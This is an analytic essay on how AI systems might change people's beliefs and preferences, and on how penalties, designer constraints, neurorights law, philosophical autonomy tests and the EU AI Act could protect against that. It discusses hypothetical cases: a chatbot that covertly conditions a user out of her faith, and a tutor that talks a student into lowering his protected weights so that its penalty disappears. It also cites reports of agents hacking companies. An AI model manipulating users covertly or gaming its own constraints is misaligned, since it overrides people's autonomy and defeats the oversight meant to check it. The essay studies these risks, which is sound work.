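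Neither paper tested the penalty on a mind. The pacing human in the 2019 grid world disappears when the agent touches him. The 2020 paper mentions recommender systems that radicalize their users as an example of a harmful side effect, but its method doesn't model any other agent.

Applied to a mind, the penalty has the same weakness as relative reachability, because *Q*<sub>i</sub> also measures what the AI can achieve. Suppose Ana's tutor could talk her out of her faith in ten exchanges and back into it in another ten. An appendix to the 2020 paper proves that if an AI can reliably get from one state to another and back in at most *k* steps each way, the value it can attain on any goal differs between the two states by at most 1 − γ<sup>*k*</sup> of the maximum, where γ is the discount factor. The proof covers Ana's case if the description of her mind is coarse enough for her to count as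 having returned. With *k* at 10 and γ at 0.996, the value used in the 2019 experiments, the difference is at most about 4%. This limit applies even to a goal that rewards the tutor for Ana's being religious, so adding her faith to the auxiliary goals would barely protect it.

The same penalty does discourage an AI from gaining influence over people. Suppose the tutor has four auxiliary goals and could attain 50% of the maximum on each after doing nothing. If it won Ana's complete trust, it could attain 60% on all four, and the fraction in the formula would be 40/200, or 0.20. Talking her out of her faith might lower one goal by 4 points and leave the others unchanged, for a fraction of 0.02. Penalizing the gain in trust more heavily suits Turner, whose main concern was AI taking power, but it doesn't help Ana keep her faith.

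A version for minds could measure the person's abilities instead. The 2020 paper mentions empathic deep Q-learning, which preserves the value that another agent can attain. If the goals were random, such a penalty would mostly protect what people need for nearly any purpose, such as literacy, a long attention span and a reliable memory. People could easily leave these off a list because they take them for granted. The penalty might also protect abilities that a person may not want protected, such as a bigot's capacity for doubt.

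It would protect particular attachments much less, because a man who forgets his mother's voice can still pursue almost any randomly chosen goal. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's bucket post, Krakovna explained that a penalty that uses no information about human preferences may rest on a description of the world that doesn't fit them. It may therefore penalize damage to something a person treasures no more than damage to something nobody wants.

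### Inferring features from behaviour

In the same discussion, Michael Cohen proposed getting that information by observing people. He asked whether an AI could find high-level features such that people seem to be optimizing simple functions of them. The AI would then be penalized only for irreversible changes to those features.

In a proposal a few sentences long, Cohen suggested that the AI record what people do and try out different ways of describing the world. It would keep vases in its description because much of what people do makes sense as an attempt to keep vases whole. It would leave out the positions of air molecules because nobody's behaviour makes sense as an attempt to control them. This would produce the state abstraction that relative reachability needs, and Cohen thought his idea might fit within the version of reachability that gives credit for similar states.

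An AI could also learn people's preferences from the way they have left things. Turner and colleagues describe work on this by Rohin Shah and others. If a room is full of unbroken vases, the people who use it must have taken care to avoid them, so a robot should too. In her reply to Armstrong, Krakovna made the related point that an AI could infer preferences from the starting state without anyone providing them.

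The method gets some easy cases right when applied to minds. Suppose the woman with a religious faith and an unread detective novel has driven 40 minutes to the same church every week through two changes of job. The simplest account of her behaviour includes her faith but not whether she knows who the murderer is, so the AI would keep the first feature and drop the second without asking her. By similar reasoning, a man who still speaks Welsh after 30 years in a city where hardly anyone else does has probably worked to keep it up.

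A memory is harder to detect, because people don't have to do anything to keep it. Someone may never mention her grandmother's kitchen and still be distraught to find that she can no longer picture it.

The larger difficulty is that people often pursue things they don't endorse, as with the viewer who wishes he didn't enjoy a film. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that this is common. People plan to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one when it is available. Hunger and poverty push them towards immediate relief. They tend to persist with a failing project they have put money or effort into, even when stopping would be better. In a randomized study before the 2018 elections in the United States, people who deactivated Facebook reported greater well-being, though their earlier behaviour had suggested that they wanted to be on it.

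Suppose a man smokes 20 cigarettes a day and will cross town at midnight to buy more. His craving is one of the features that best explain his behaviour. An AI that had to keep the craving reachable would be penalized for helping him quit so completely that it never returned. A better model might also account for the nicotine patches in his bathroom and his three attempts to stop. But those conflict with his smoking, and counting cigarettes and patches won't settle which behaviour reflects what he wants to keep.

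Behaviour can also reflect other people's power. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how inequality shapes people's preferences about work, risk and obedience. A woman brought up to defer to her husband may do so a dozen times a day. An AI that inferred her protected features from her behaviour would rank deference near the top and leave out an ambition she had never been able to act on.

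Inference can also be steered. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed in their posts. An AI that shapes a person's behaviour and then infers features from it can influence the list of protected features without asking the person anything.

### Five constraints set by designers

Kanwal and Tran propose their own common list. Its five entries are limits on how an AI may change a person's preferences, though two come close to naming features that everyone's mind should have. They presented the framework, a mathematical sketch, at a workshop in January 2026 and reported no experiments.

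| Constraint | What it requires of the AI | What designers have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict among the person's wants, goals, identity and values within a limit | How to measure conflict and how much to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | Keep the person's dissatisfaction, looking back, within a limit | When the person looks back and how much regret to allow |
| Bounded influence | Keep the person's preferences near where they would otherwise have been | The comparison, the measure of distance and the limits |
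| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences | Which beliefs count and what evidence to trust |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Preserve the person's options when it is unclear what they want | How to measure options and uncertainty |

Bounded influence has the most detailed formula:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t$$

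θ<sub>t</sub> is the state of the person's preferences at time *t*. The policy π is what the AI plans to do, and π<sub>0</sub> is a baseline. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would do. The function *d* measures the distance between the preferences expected under the two policies. *B* limits the sum of these distances up to the final time *T*, and δ<sub>max</sub> limits the distance at any one time.

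Suppose a study plan would weaken Ana's religious commitment, scored from 0 to 1, by a further 0.02 each month compared with the baseline. After 12 months the gap is 0.24, and the monthly gaps add up to 1.56. If *B* is 2 and δ<sub>max</sub> is 0.2, the total stays within *B*, but the gap exceeds δ<sub>max</sub> in the eleventh month. Kanwal and Tran describe δ<sub>max</sub> as a limit on the speed of change. As written, it limits the size of the gap, so even a very slow drift will eventually reach it.

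These limits are stricter than a reachability penalty because they rule out any plan that breaks them, whereas a valuable enough plan can outweigh a penalty. They are less strict in that bounded influence, like Carroll and colleagues' penalty on recommenders, ignores how hard a change would be to reverse. A new enthusiasm that Ana could drop tomorrow therefore counts as much today as an equally large change that she could never reverse.

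The limits also apply to everyone in the same way unless designers build in differences. If *d* treats all preferences alike, the limits have the same drawback that equal weights had for Ana and Ben. Designers could give religion more weight, but that weight would apply to everyone.

Inner coherence has a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support their family but whose work begins to damage it. They suggest changing the goal of earning more so that it serves the deeper commitment again. But the formula adds up disagreement among the layers without specifying which layer should change. An AI could satisfy it equally well by making the person care less about their family. Some people also value their inner conflicts. A priest who has argued with himself about God for 40 years may think of the argument as part of his faith, and an AI that settled it either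 way would take away something he values.

Empowerment under uncertainty comes closest to a reachability penalty that works for minds. It concerns how much control the person has over their own future, including their future beliefs and preferences, so it avoids the problem with measuring the AI's abilities. But Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it, and the more confident the AI is that it knows what Ana wants, the less reason it has to keep her other options open.

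Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues. A meta-preference usually belongs to the person, like the wish to enjoy mushrooms, but these five belong to the designers. A user might share them, but the framework doesn't depend on whether she does. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the constraints are one possible set, based on normative choices, and that an AI may need to intervene more when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

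### Mental integrity and psychological continuity in law

Lawmakers have more experience than AI designers in deciding what to protect in everyone. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed four rights in response to devices that read or alter brain activity. Two of them, mental integrity and psychological continuity, resemble protected features.

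On their definition, an action threatens mental integrity if it involves direct access to a person's neural signals and manipulation of them, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Hijacking the signals from someone's brain-controlled wheelchair might meet all three conditions. A chatbot that talked Ana out of her faith would not meet the first condition, because it works through words.

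Psychological continuity is a broader right that protects people's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes that others make without their consent, even when the changes do no harm. Ienca and Andorno were partly concerned about side effects of medical treatment. In a study of patients who had electrodes implanted to stimulate the brain, more than half said they felt unfamiliar to themselves afterwards, and one reported feeling "like a robot". But Ienca and Andorno also applied the right where there is no implant, to advertisements with images too brief for viewers to notice. An AI that gradually changed someone's preferences without their noticing would raise much the same concern, although they define the right in terms of the underlying brain activity.

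Unlike a designation, both rights protect the whole mind by default, and the person gives permission for particular changes. This suits people who would never think to list their attention span. It works best when someone proposes a definite procedure, such as an operation, and can explain the risks beforehand. Ana agreed to a year of exam preparation, but it is unclear whether she also agreed to a weaker faith. If the tutor asked her, the tutor would again be choosing how to word the question.

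Consent isn't always decisive, either. Ienca and Andorno leave open whether society could, after extensive public debate, override these rights for persistent violent offenders. The same question arises for the man who hates his neighbours, except that a legislature would answer it instead of a developer.

Existing law protects mental integrity but says little about what it is. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) finds the right in Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 17 of the UN's disability convention, but no definition in either. Chile's Congress approved a constitutional reform on physical and mental integrity in April 2021, according to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*. Scholars disagree about whether new rights are necessary. An advisory committee to the UN Human Rights Council leans towards adapting existing rights,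 according to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025).

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance on which governments can base national policies. According to a 2026 guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions, the Recommendation applies to technologies that interact with the nervous system and to data, such as eye movements, from which others could infer a person's mental state. It rules out pressuring people to use neurotechnology and requires workplace use to be opt-in. It also calls for governments to address recommender systems and nudging. A chatbot on an ordinary phone would probably fall outside its main provisions, and governments still have to write those provisions into law.

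### Deciding for other people

Methods that protect features the person has not chosen are hardest for an AI to steer when they use the least information about that person. Random auxiliary goals don't rely on answers that an AI could influence, but they also carry no information about Ana. Observing her behaviour provides some, but the AI may change how she behaves. Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement depends on how she judges events afterwards, which somebody has to ask about or infer. The legal rights depend on her consent.

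These methods also let someone else decide what is essential to Ana. When the goals are random, a designer still chooses how to describe the states that the rewards apply to, and if the description leaves out religious faith, the method can't protect hers. Even a psychologist who knows much more than Ana about which commitments usually matter to people may be wrong about which ones matter to her.

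The errors would probably affect some people more than others. People who rarely pray might well put friendship, curiosity and creative work on the list but leave off a nun's vocation, treating it as a career preference. The AI would then incur no penalty if she lost her vocation, and nobody would have given her the chance to object.

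## The case for protecting how minds change instead of chosen features

Suppose Ruth and Clare are equally devout, and each gives her religious commitment a weight of 0.6 in her designation. Ruth asks an AI for the best arguments for and against belief in God. She reads for a year, argues with her priest and stops believing. Clare only chats with an AI about her day. Without telling her, it replies a little more warmly when she is dismissive about religion and a little more coolly when she mentions prayer. After a year she has stopped believing too, and she thinks she just grew out of it.

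Assume that neither would have lost her commitment without the AI, and that its reachability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2 for both. The loss is 0.7, so the penalty is 0.42 in each case. If each AI's plan was worth 0.25 and β was 1, as for Ana's tutor, the penalty would have stopped one AI from conditioning Clare and the other from answering Ruth's questions. Yet only Clare seems to have grounds for complaint. Some philosophers and lawmakers have concluded that whether a change wrongs a person depends on how it comes about. If they are right, an AI should avoid certain ways of changing people's minds, whichever features change.

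### Preference-change preferences

Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what preferences a person has, from preference-change preferences, which concern how those preferences form. Clare may be happy as an unbeliever and still object to the way she became one. The change would then fit her meta-preferences but not her preference-change preferences. Ruth could be in the opposite position. She may have hoped to keep her faith but also thought that if honest arguments could end it, they should.

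Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn to explain why hidden influence is wrong. A person who is unaware of the process that gave her a preference can't correctly understand why she has it. Clare's belief that she grew out of religion is false, and she can't correct it by introspection. On Colburn's account, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

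A rule about how an AI may change people's minds doesn't need a list of protected features. A nun and a trade unionist might list different features, but both can object to hidden conditioning. The rule also covers anything they would forget to list, and it doesn't need updating when they take up new interests.

But someone has to decide which methods to rule out. Franklin and colleagues take much of their guidance from behavioural scientists. Cass Sunstein regards influence as manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Richard Thaler objects to "sludge", which includes making a sensible action needlessly slow or complicated. Franklin and colleagues count such guidance as preference-change preferences, although it is expert opinion about what people should accept. Users might disagree with it, as they might with Kanwal and Tran's five constraints.

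### Christman's test

Not everyone agrees that the history of a preference matters. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), held that people are responsible for acting on a desire they stand behind wholeheartedly, however they came to have it, provided it fits with the rest of their mind. By the same reasoning, Clare's unbelief is as much her own as Ruth's. One objection is that Clare's approval of her unbelief may itself need approving. Another is that this view would allow an AI to produce any state of mind as long as it also produced the person's approval of it.

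In 1991, John Christman proposed a test of whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire, based on how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, set out the test's three conditions. First, she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Clare fails this test if she would have resisted had she noticed the pattern in the AI's replies.

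Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, later asked instead whether a person would disavow a trait if she learned how she came by it. He imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt. Someone else may think his upbringing was too restrictive but accept the way he turned out. A person who disavows a trait feels constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects, which goes beyond regretting it.

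Christman wrote about traits that people have, so applying his test to a lost faith means asking about the unbelief that replaced it. Clare might be furious with the AI and still find, on reflection, that she doesn't believe in God and doesn't want to. She would fail the 1991 test but pass the later one. The 1991 test is more useful for restraining an AI, which has to choose a method before anyone knows whether the person will accept the result.

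Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, points out another weakness in the later test. The person's reaction depends on her current mind, which the manipulator may have shaped. If the AI had also taught Clare not to care where her opinions came from, the news wouldn't bother her. Christman partly allows for this by excluding reflection under influences that guarantee its result. His examples include drugs, torture and an education that severely limits people's chances to raise questions.

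That exclusion makes ordinary upbringing a hard case. Suppose a girl's parents take her to church every Sunday and send her to a church school, and as an adult she is glad they did. At some point, the school's limits on asking questions would become severe enough to invalidate her approval. Christman doesn't say where that point is, and he admits that the condition needs refining because everyone's self-reflection is distorted to some extent. An AI tutor for children would need a more exact standard.

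Carrying out the test could also do harm. Christman describes a long-married couple, one of whom announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of the relationship. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the news may unsettle them both. He thinks something similar can happen within one mind. An AI that took Ruth through the history of her faith to find out whether she would disavow it might weaken the faith.

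### Mele on bypassed capacities

Alfred Mele's account focuses on how the process affects a person's control over her own mind. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, which Weimer quotes at length, Mele calls a value compelled if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values rationally, and as a result is practically unable to shed it. She is unable to shed it because her psychology keeps her from creating the conditions that would let her do so, and nothing else will create them.

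Mele made two exceptions. The bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it herself, as someone might by paying a hypnotist to cure her fear of flying. The value also doesn't count as compelled if she has, or once had, other values that would lead her to identify with it, unless those other values also came from bypassing she didn't ask for and she can't shed them.

Ruth used her capacities for a year, so her unbelief is not compelled. Clare's AI bypassed her capacities, but her unbelief is compelled only if she is stuck with it. Being stuck with an attitude is much the same as being unable to reach any state of mind without it, so Mele's definition requires both a bad method and a loss of reachability. Being stuck with unbelief still differs a little from being unable to return to faith, since Clare might shed her unbelief and end up in permanent doubt.

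Mele now defends a narrower condition, which concerns moral responsibility. It applies to someone who was responsible for his long-standing values, which ruled out even wanting to do a certain thing. Manipulators then suddenly transform those values without his consent, and he acts on the implanted ones. In one of Mele's cases, an exceptionally nice woman who worked hard to become so wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. She may endorse her new desires as wholeheartedly as Frankfurt requires, but it is hard to blame her for acting on them.

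The word "suddenly" excludes cases like Clare's, in which the change took a year of slightly warmer and cooler replies. The condition therefore doesn't settle whether she is responsible for her unbelief, even though hers is the kind of change an everyday chatbot is most likely to cause.

Young children fall outside it too. Mele imagines manipulators giving a kind little boy, Mickey, a rascal's values overnight. The next morning, Mickey is gleefully unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him but concedes that the condition doesn't apply, because a small child has no long-standing values of his own making. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks it is "just dumb luck" which values children start with.

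Parents also instil values before a child can assess them, and many people never shed those values. If this counts as bypassing the child's capacities, kindness learned at three may be compelled. But if a three-year-old has too few capacities to bypass, an AI that conditions him bypasses nothing. Mele's remarks about Mickey suggest a way to avoid both results. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, so he had a little control over his values, and the manipulators overrode it. Good parents mostly shape a child's values through that kind of control. Whether an AI companion is a manipulator is a matter of degree, depending on how much of that control it overrides.

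Another of Mele's cases makes it harder to judge a change by its method alone. Phil is a generous man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele doubts that most readers would deny Phil credit for helping. The surgeons wronged Phil, but because of what they changed, their interference seems to matter much less than turning a kind person into a killer.

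### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain methods of influencing people. Franklin and colleagues cited a 2021 draft, which covered only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. The final version, which has applied since 2 February 2025, adds purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques and other kinds of significant harm. It also covers systems that distort people's behaviour without anyone intending it.

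According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a practice must meet four conditions at once to be prohibited. The technique must also plausibly lead to the harm by distorting behaviour.

| Condition | Does Clare's chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes, if a company offers it there |
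| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, since its changes of tone work without her noticing |
| The aim or effect is to distort her behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have | Arguably, if she decides to stop going to church |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful |

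The harms the Commission discusses are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic. Clare is in good health and good spirits and has lost no money. A regulator might struggle to classify the loss of her religion as any of these harms, though she would once have thought it worse than all of them.

Because its ban requires harm, the Act also permits some covert methods. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The chatbot falls outside the ban because temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the long-term benefits outweigh the discomfort. Someone with a strong preference against hidden influence could reasonably object to this chatbot even if it worked.

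The Commission advises that long-lasting or irreversible harm will typically be significant, while brief and reversible effects may not be. A reachability estimate could be useful evidence of whether a harm is significant, but only after a regulator has accepted that the person suffered a harm of the right kind.

The Commission also has to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. In its account, persuaders are open about their aims, give accurate information and leave people able to evaluate it. They can appeal to emotion as well as reason. Ruth's reading would count as persuasion. Manipulation is usually covert, though it can include techniques that people notice but can't resist. Consent can matter, as it does in Mele's exception for bypassing that people arrange themselves. The Commission would allow software that teaches a language through subliminal cues if its users understand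 this and freely agree.

A chatbot like Clare's may have picked up its habits in training without its developers knowing. The Commission points out that systems can learn manipulation from examples in their training data or from human feedback that rewards it, and the ban can apply in such cases. The ban generally doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

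National authorities enforce the ban for most AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The power to enforce it began on 2 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, since then, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have also faced enforcement of a separate duty to address risks including harmful manipulation.

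*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this case as the first test of the rules, but it is not about manipulation. A hacked company can usually discover the damage and report it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the manipulation ban may complain to the authorities, but Clare doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

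### Open, accepted and irreversible changes

A person can lose something important without anyone using an objectionable method. Ana's tutor hides nothing, and she agrees to its timetable, but she then stops going to church, and her faith weakens as a result. Franklin and colleagues' account of preference change explains how this can happen, because people's behaviour shapes what they want as well as the other way round. A ban on manipulation gives the tutor no reason even to mention the risk.

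Mele's example of this problem is Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful reflection, makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience from the inside. She later judges the experiment too dangerous but can't get rid of the craving. Weimer observes that under Mele's 1995 theory the craving isn't compelled, because Alice used her own capacities to bring it about. A reachability penalty could have penalized an AI for helping her if her designation included a life without the craving.

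Weimer thinks it would ask too much to repair the theory by requiring that people always be able to shed their attitudes. Martin Luther supposedly told his accusers, "Here I stand; I can do no other", and a devoted father may be just as unable to stop caring about his children. Neither seems to lack control over his own values. Weimer would doubt Luther's control only if Luther could not take in strong evidence against his views or could not change his values in response. Such evidence might be proof that a rebellious translator had invented the relevant passages of the Bible.

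Willpower isn't enough either. Weimer describes another addict, Beth, who could give up heroin if she decided to, but whose addiction keeps her from ever thinking rationally about whether she should. A penalty based on what she could do if she tried would miss this problem, just as it would miss Ana's loss if Ana came to think religion childish. Weimer concludes that people need to be able to recognise when new information should change their attitudes, and to make that change.

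This would protect people from some changes they had openly accepted. But the ability to reconsider is itself a feature of a person's mind, so a rule about methods would protect at least one feature if it included Weimer's repair.

### Letting people designate methods

Rules about methods work better alongside the designation than in place of it. People could say how an AI may influence them as well as what it must keep reachable. They are likely to disagree about which methods to allow. One believer may want an AI never to appeal to her emotions on religious questions. Another may think that faith is largely a matter of emotion and that an AI which offers only dry arguments has already taken a side.

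Nobody appears to have published such a scheme for AI systems, but it requires only a small addition to the score for a plan that uses method *m*:

$$\text{score}=V-\beta\,c_m\sum_i w_i\max\big(r_i^{\text{baseline}}-r_i^{\text{plan}},\,0\big)$$

The person sets *c*<sub>m</sub> between 0 and 1 for each method. At 1, the loss of reachability counts in full, and at 0 it doesn't count. She can also forbid a method, and the AI must then reject any plan that uses it. Suppose Ruth sets *c*<sub>m</sub> at 0.25 for study she has asked for, leaves it at 1 for timetables, and forbids hidden conditioning. The table compares three plans that would each lower the reachability of her commitment from 0.9 to 0.2. As before, each plan is worth 0.25 and β is 1.

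| What Ruth designates | Study she asked for | Hidden conditioning | A timetable she agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | Refused (0.42) | Refused (0.42) | Refused (0.42) |
| Methods only | Goes ahead | Refused | Goes ahead |
| Features and methods | Goes ahead (0.105) | Refused | Refused (0.42) |

Only the option in the last row lets an argument change Ruth's mind and still protects her from a timetable that would quietly end her religious life. Forbidding conditioning also protects her better than the penalty does, because any plan to condition her worth more than 0.42 would outweigh the penalty. If she wanted the timetable anyway, she could lower *c*<sub>m</sub> for it, preferably after the AI had told her how it expected the timetable to affect her faith.

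Measuring reachability also helps when nobody has recognised how an AI is changing someone's mind. An AI might learn to condition people through its tone of voice without classifying this as conditioning, and its developers might not think to look for it. But if Clare's commitment were becoming much harder to return to and no permitted method explained the change, an auditor would know to investigate.

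The discount counts some ways of changing Ruth's mind less heavily than others, so an AI with a reason to weaken her faith would do best to give her honest arguments selected from one side. Limiting the discount to questions that Ruth raises herself would reduce this risk, but an AI that talks with her every day can influence which questions occur to her.

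## What happens when the AI can influence the choice itself

An AI that can influence which questions occur to Ruth can also influence which mental features she designates. When a designation blocks the AI's plan, changing the designation may be easier than changing the plan, so the AI may have an incentive to interfere. Even if no AI had any reason to interfere, there would still be a problem about authority. A designation expresses preferences that the person got from somewhere, and we need to explain why an AI should obey those preferences in particular.

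### How Ben's penalty disappears

Ben gave 0.6 of his designation's weight to his musical taste and 0.4 to a childhood memory, so the penalty for his tutor's study plan was 0.36. The plan was worth only 0.25, so the tutor rejected it and scored 0.

Suppose the tutor can talk to Ben about his priorities before it proposes the plan. It asks whether he will still care about jazz when he is forty and tells him how many people regret failing an exam. Ben moves all the weight to his memory, which studying doesn't affect. The penalty falls from 0.36 to 0, and the plan goes ahead with a score of 0.25, even though it makes his taste for jazz just as hard to recover as it would have under his original designation.

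The tutor only has to persuade him partly. If he lowers the weight of his taste to 0.4, the penalty is 0.24 and the plan just passes. But each further reduction raises the score, so the tutor has a reason to continue until the weight reaches zero. Even if getting there used up lesson time worth 0.05, the tutor would score 0.20, still better than giving up the plan.

This problem can arise without anyone designing the tutor to be devious, because the formula for the score leaves open when to read the weights. If the tutor has to use the weights from before the conversation, the plan to persuade Ben and then start the course scores 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, so persuading him gains the tutor nothing. If it uses the weights from afterwards, the same plan scores 0.25. A developer who wanted to respect Ben's latest wishes would probably choose the later weights.

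An AI tutor that learns by trial and error could learn to influence which mental features students designate, without planning to. Suppose its training rewards high scores, and students who have talked with it about their futures tend to make choices that leave more room for study. Training would then reinforce those conversations.

### The regress of authority

Now suppose the tutor has nothing to gain either way. On Monday Ben designates his music, and on Tuesday, after an ordinary conversation, he designates only the memory. The tutor has to follow one of these designations, and it could pick the one that Ben, on reflection, wants it to follow. But that wish is a meta-preference, and Ben acquired it somewhere too, perhaps from the tutor. This leads to the regress of authority, in which whatever certifies the designation seems to need certifying as well.

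Philosophers ran into the same regress when they tried to explain what makes a desire a person's own. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) ranks desires in levels. A desire for a drug is first-order, and a meta-preference about that desire is second-order. The political theorist Rostbøll illustrates this with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants the drug but hates his addiction and wishes he didn't want it. For Frankfurt, that second-order wish is the one that is the addict's own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A designation resembles a set of second-order wishes, since Ben uses it to pick out the attitudes he wants to be able to keep.

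Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, having several that conflict and not caring which wins. If a desire counts as his own only when a higher-order desire endorses it, that higher-order desire needs endorsing too, and so on without end. Irving Thalberg asked in 1978 why anyone should assume that the higher attitude is more genuinely the person's than the lower one. Marilyn Friedman argued in the 1980s that the higher one can be less genuine. A woman brought up to believe that her place is in the home may approve of that role whenever she reflects on it, but her frustration with it may be a better guide to what she wants.

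Friedman's objection applies to designations. Ben may sincerely list only the memory and still stop outside every bar where a band is playing. An AI that treated his designation as final would ignore his behavior, which is better evidence.

Frankfurt had two replies to the regress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. He first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments". Someone who commits himself decisively to a desire settles the question at every higher level at once. Frankfurt compared this to checking a sum, where a person who has checked and is sure of the answer can stop without being arbitrary, even though he could check again. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone is confident about it. If the tutor has made Ben confident that music doesn't matter to him, Ben has no comparable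 right answer to check that confidence against.

Frankfurt later appealed to "satisfaction", which he described as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. An absence is not a further attitude, so it needs no endorsement, and the regress stops. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that decisive identification and satisfaction both stop the regress but argues that, as criteria for being a person, the first demands too much and the second too little. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the satisfaction account fails because it relies on the person's own attitudes to his desires.

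Taylor's complaint is the important one when an AI is involved, because a tutor that changed Ben's taste could also leave him satisfied with the change. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates structural answers, like Frankfurt's, from procedural ones, like Christman's and Mele's, which depend on how the person acquired the desire. Somebody could use a procedural answer to object to the tutor's influence, but only if they knew what the tutor had done.

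Watson's alternative was to give authority to a person's judgements about what is worth doing, rather than to any desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this attitude as a judgement that one's action makes sense in terms of one's values. His approach avoids the hierarchy of desires, but people increasingly ask AI systems to make such judgements for them.

### Evidence of influence

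In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of the main model's ratings were within one step of a human's.

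One of Sharma and colleagues' categories was the potential for distorted value judgements, which arises when users hand moral questions over to the AI, so that its values could override their own. In a severe case, for example, a user says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In the 7,883 moderate or severe cases that the researchers summarised, users nearly always asked for a verdict, often about a partner or relative, and rarely argued with the one they got.

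The researchers found no conversation in the December sample in which a user had demonstrably made a judgement false to their own values. But they could detect such a judgement only if the user recognised it and expressed regret in the same conversation, so they would have missed users who didn't notice that their values had shifted.

Users' ratings also support this. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for value distortion. They did so less often than average when there were signs that distortion had occurred, probably because those signs included regret. Liking a conversation is not satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense, but the pattern is a reason not to treat contentment as proof that a judgement is someone's own. Training may not correct for this. Sharma and colleagues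 tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will favour. They used it to select answers to 360 prompts written to invite the AI to take over a user's judgement, and answers that did so became neither much more nor much less common.

The study is good evidence that some people invite an AI to judge for them. It provides no evidence about how often their values change as a result, because it did not follow users from one conversation to the next or measure what they valued before and after.

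*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did measure change, though in a different kind of attitude. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

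Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people by about 13.9 points compared with the control group. The elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practising against the AI and studying its replies. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

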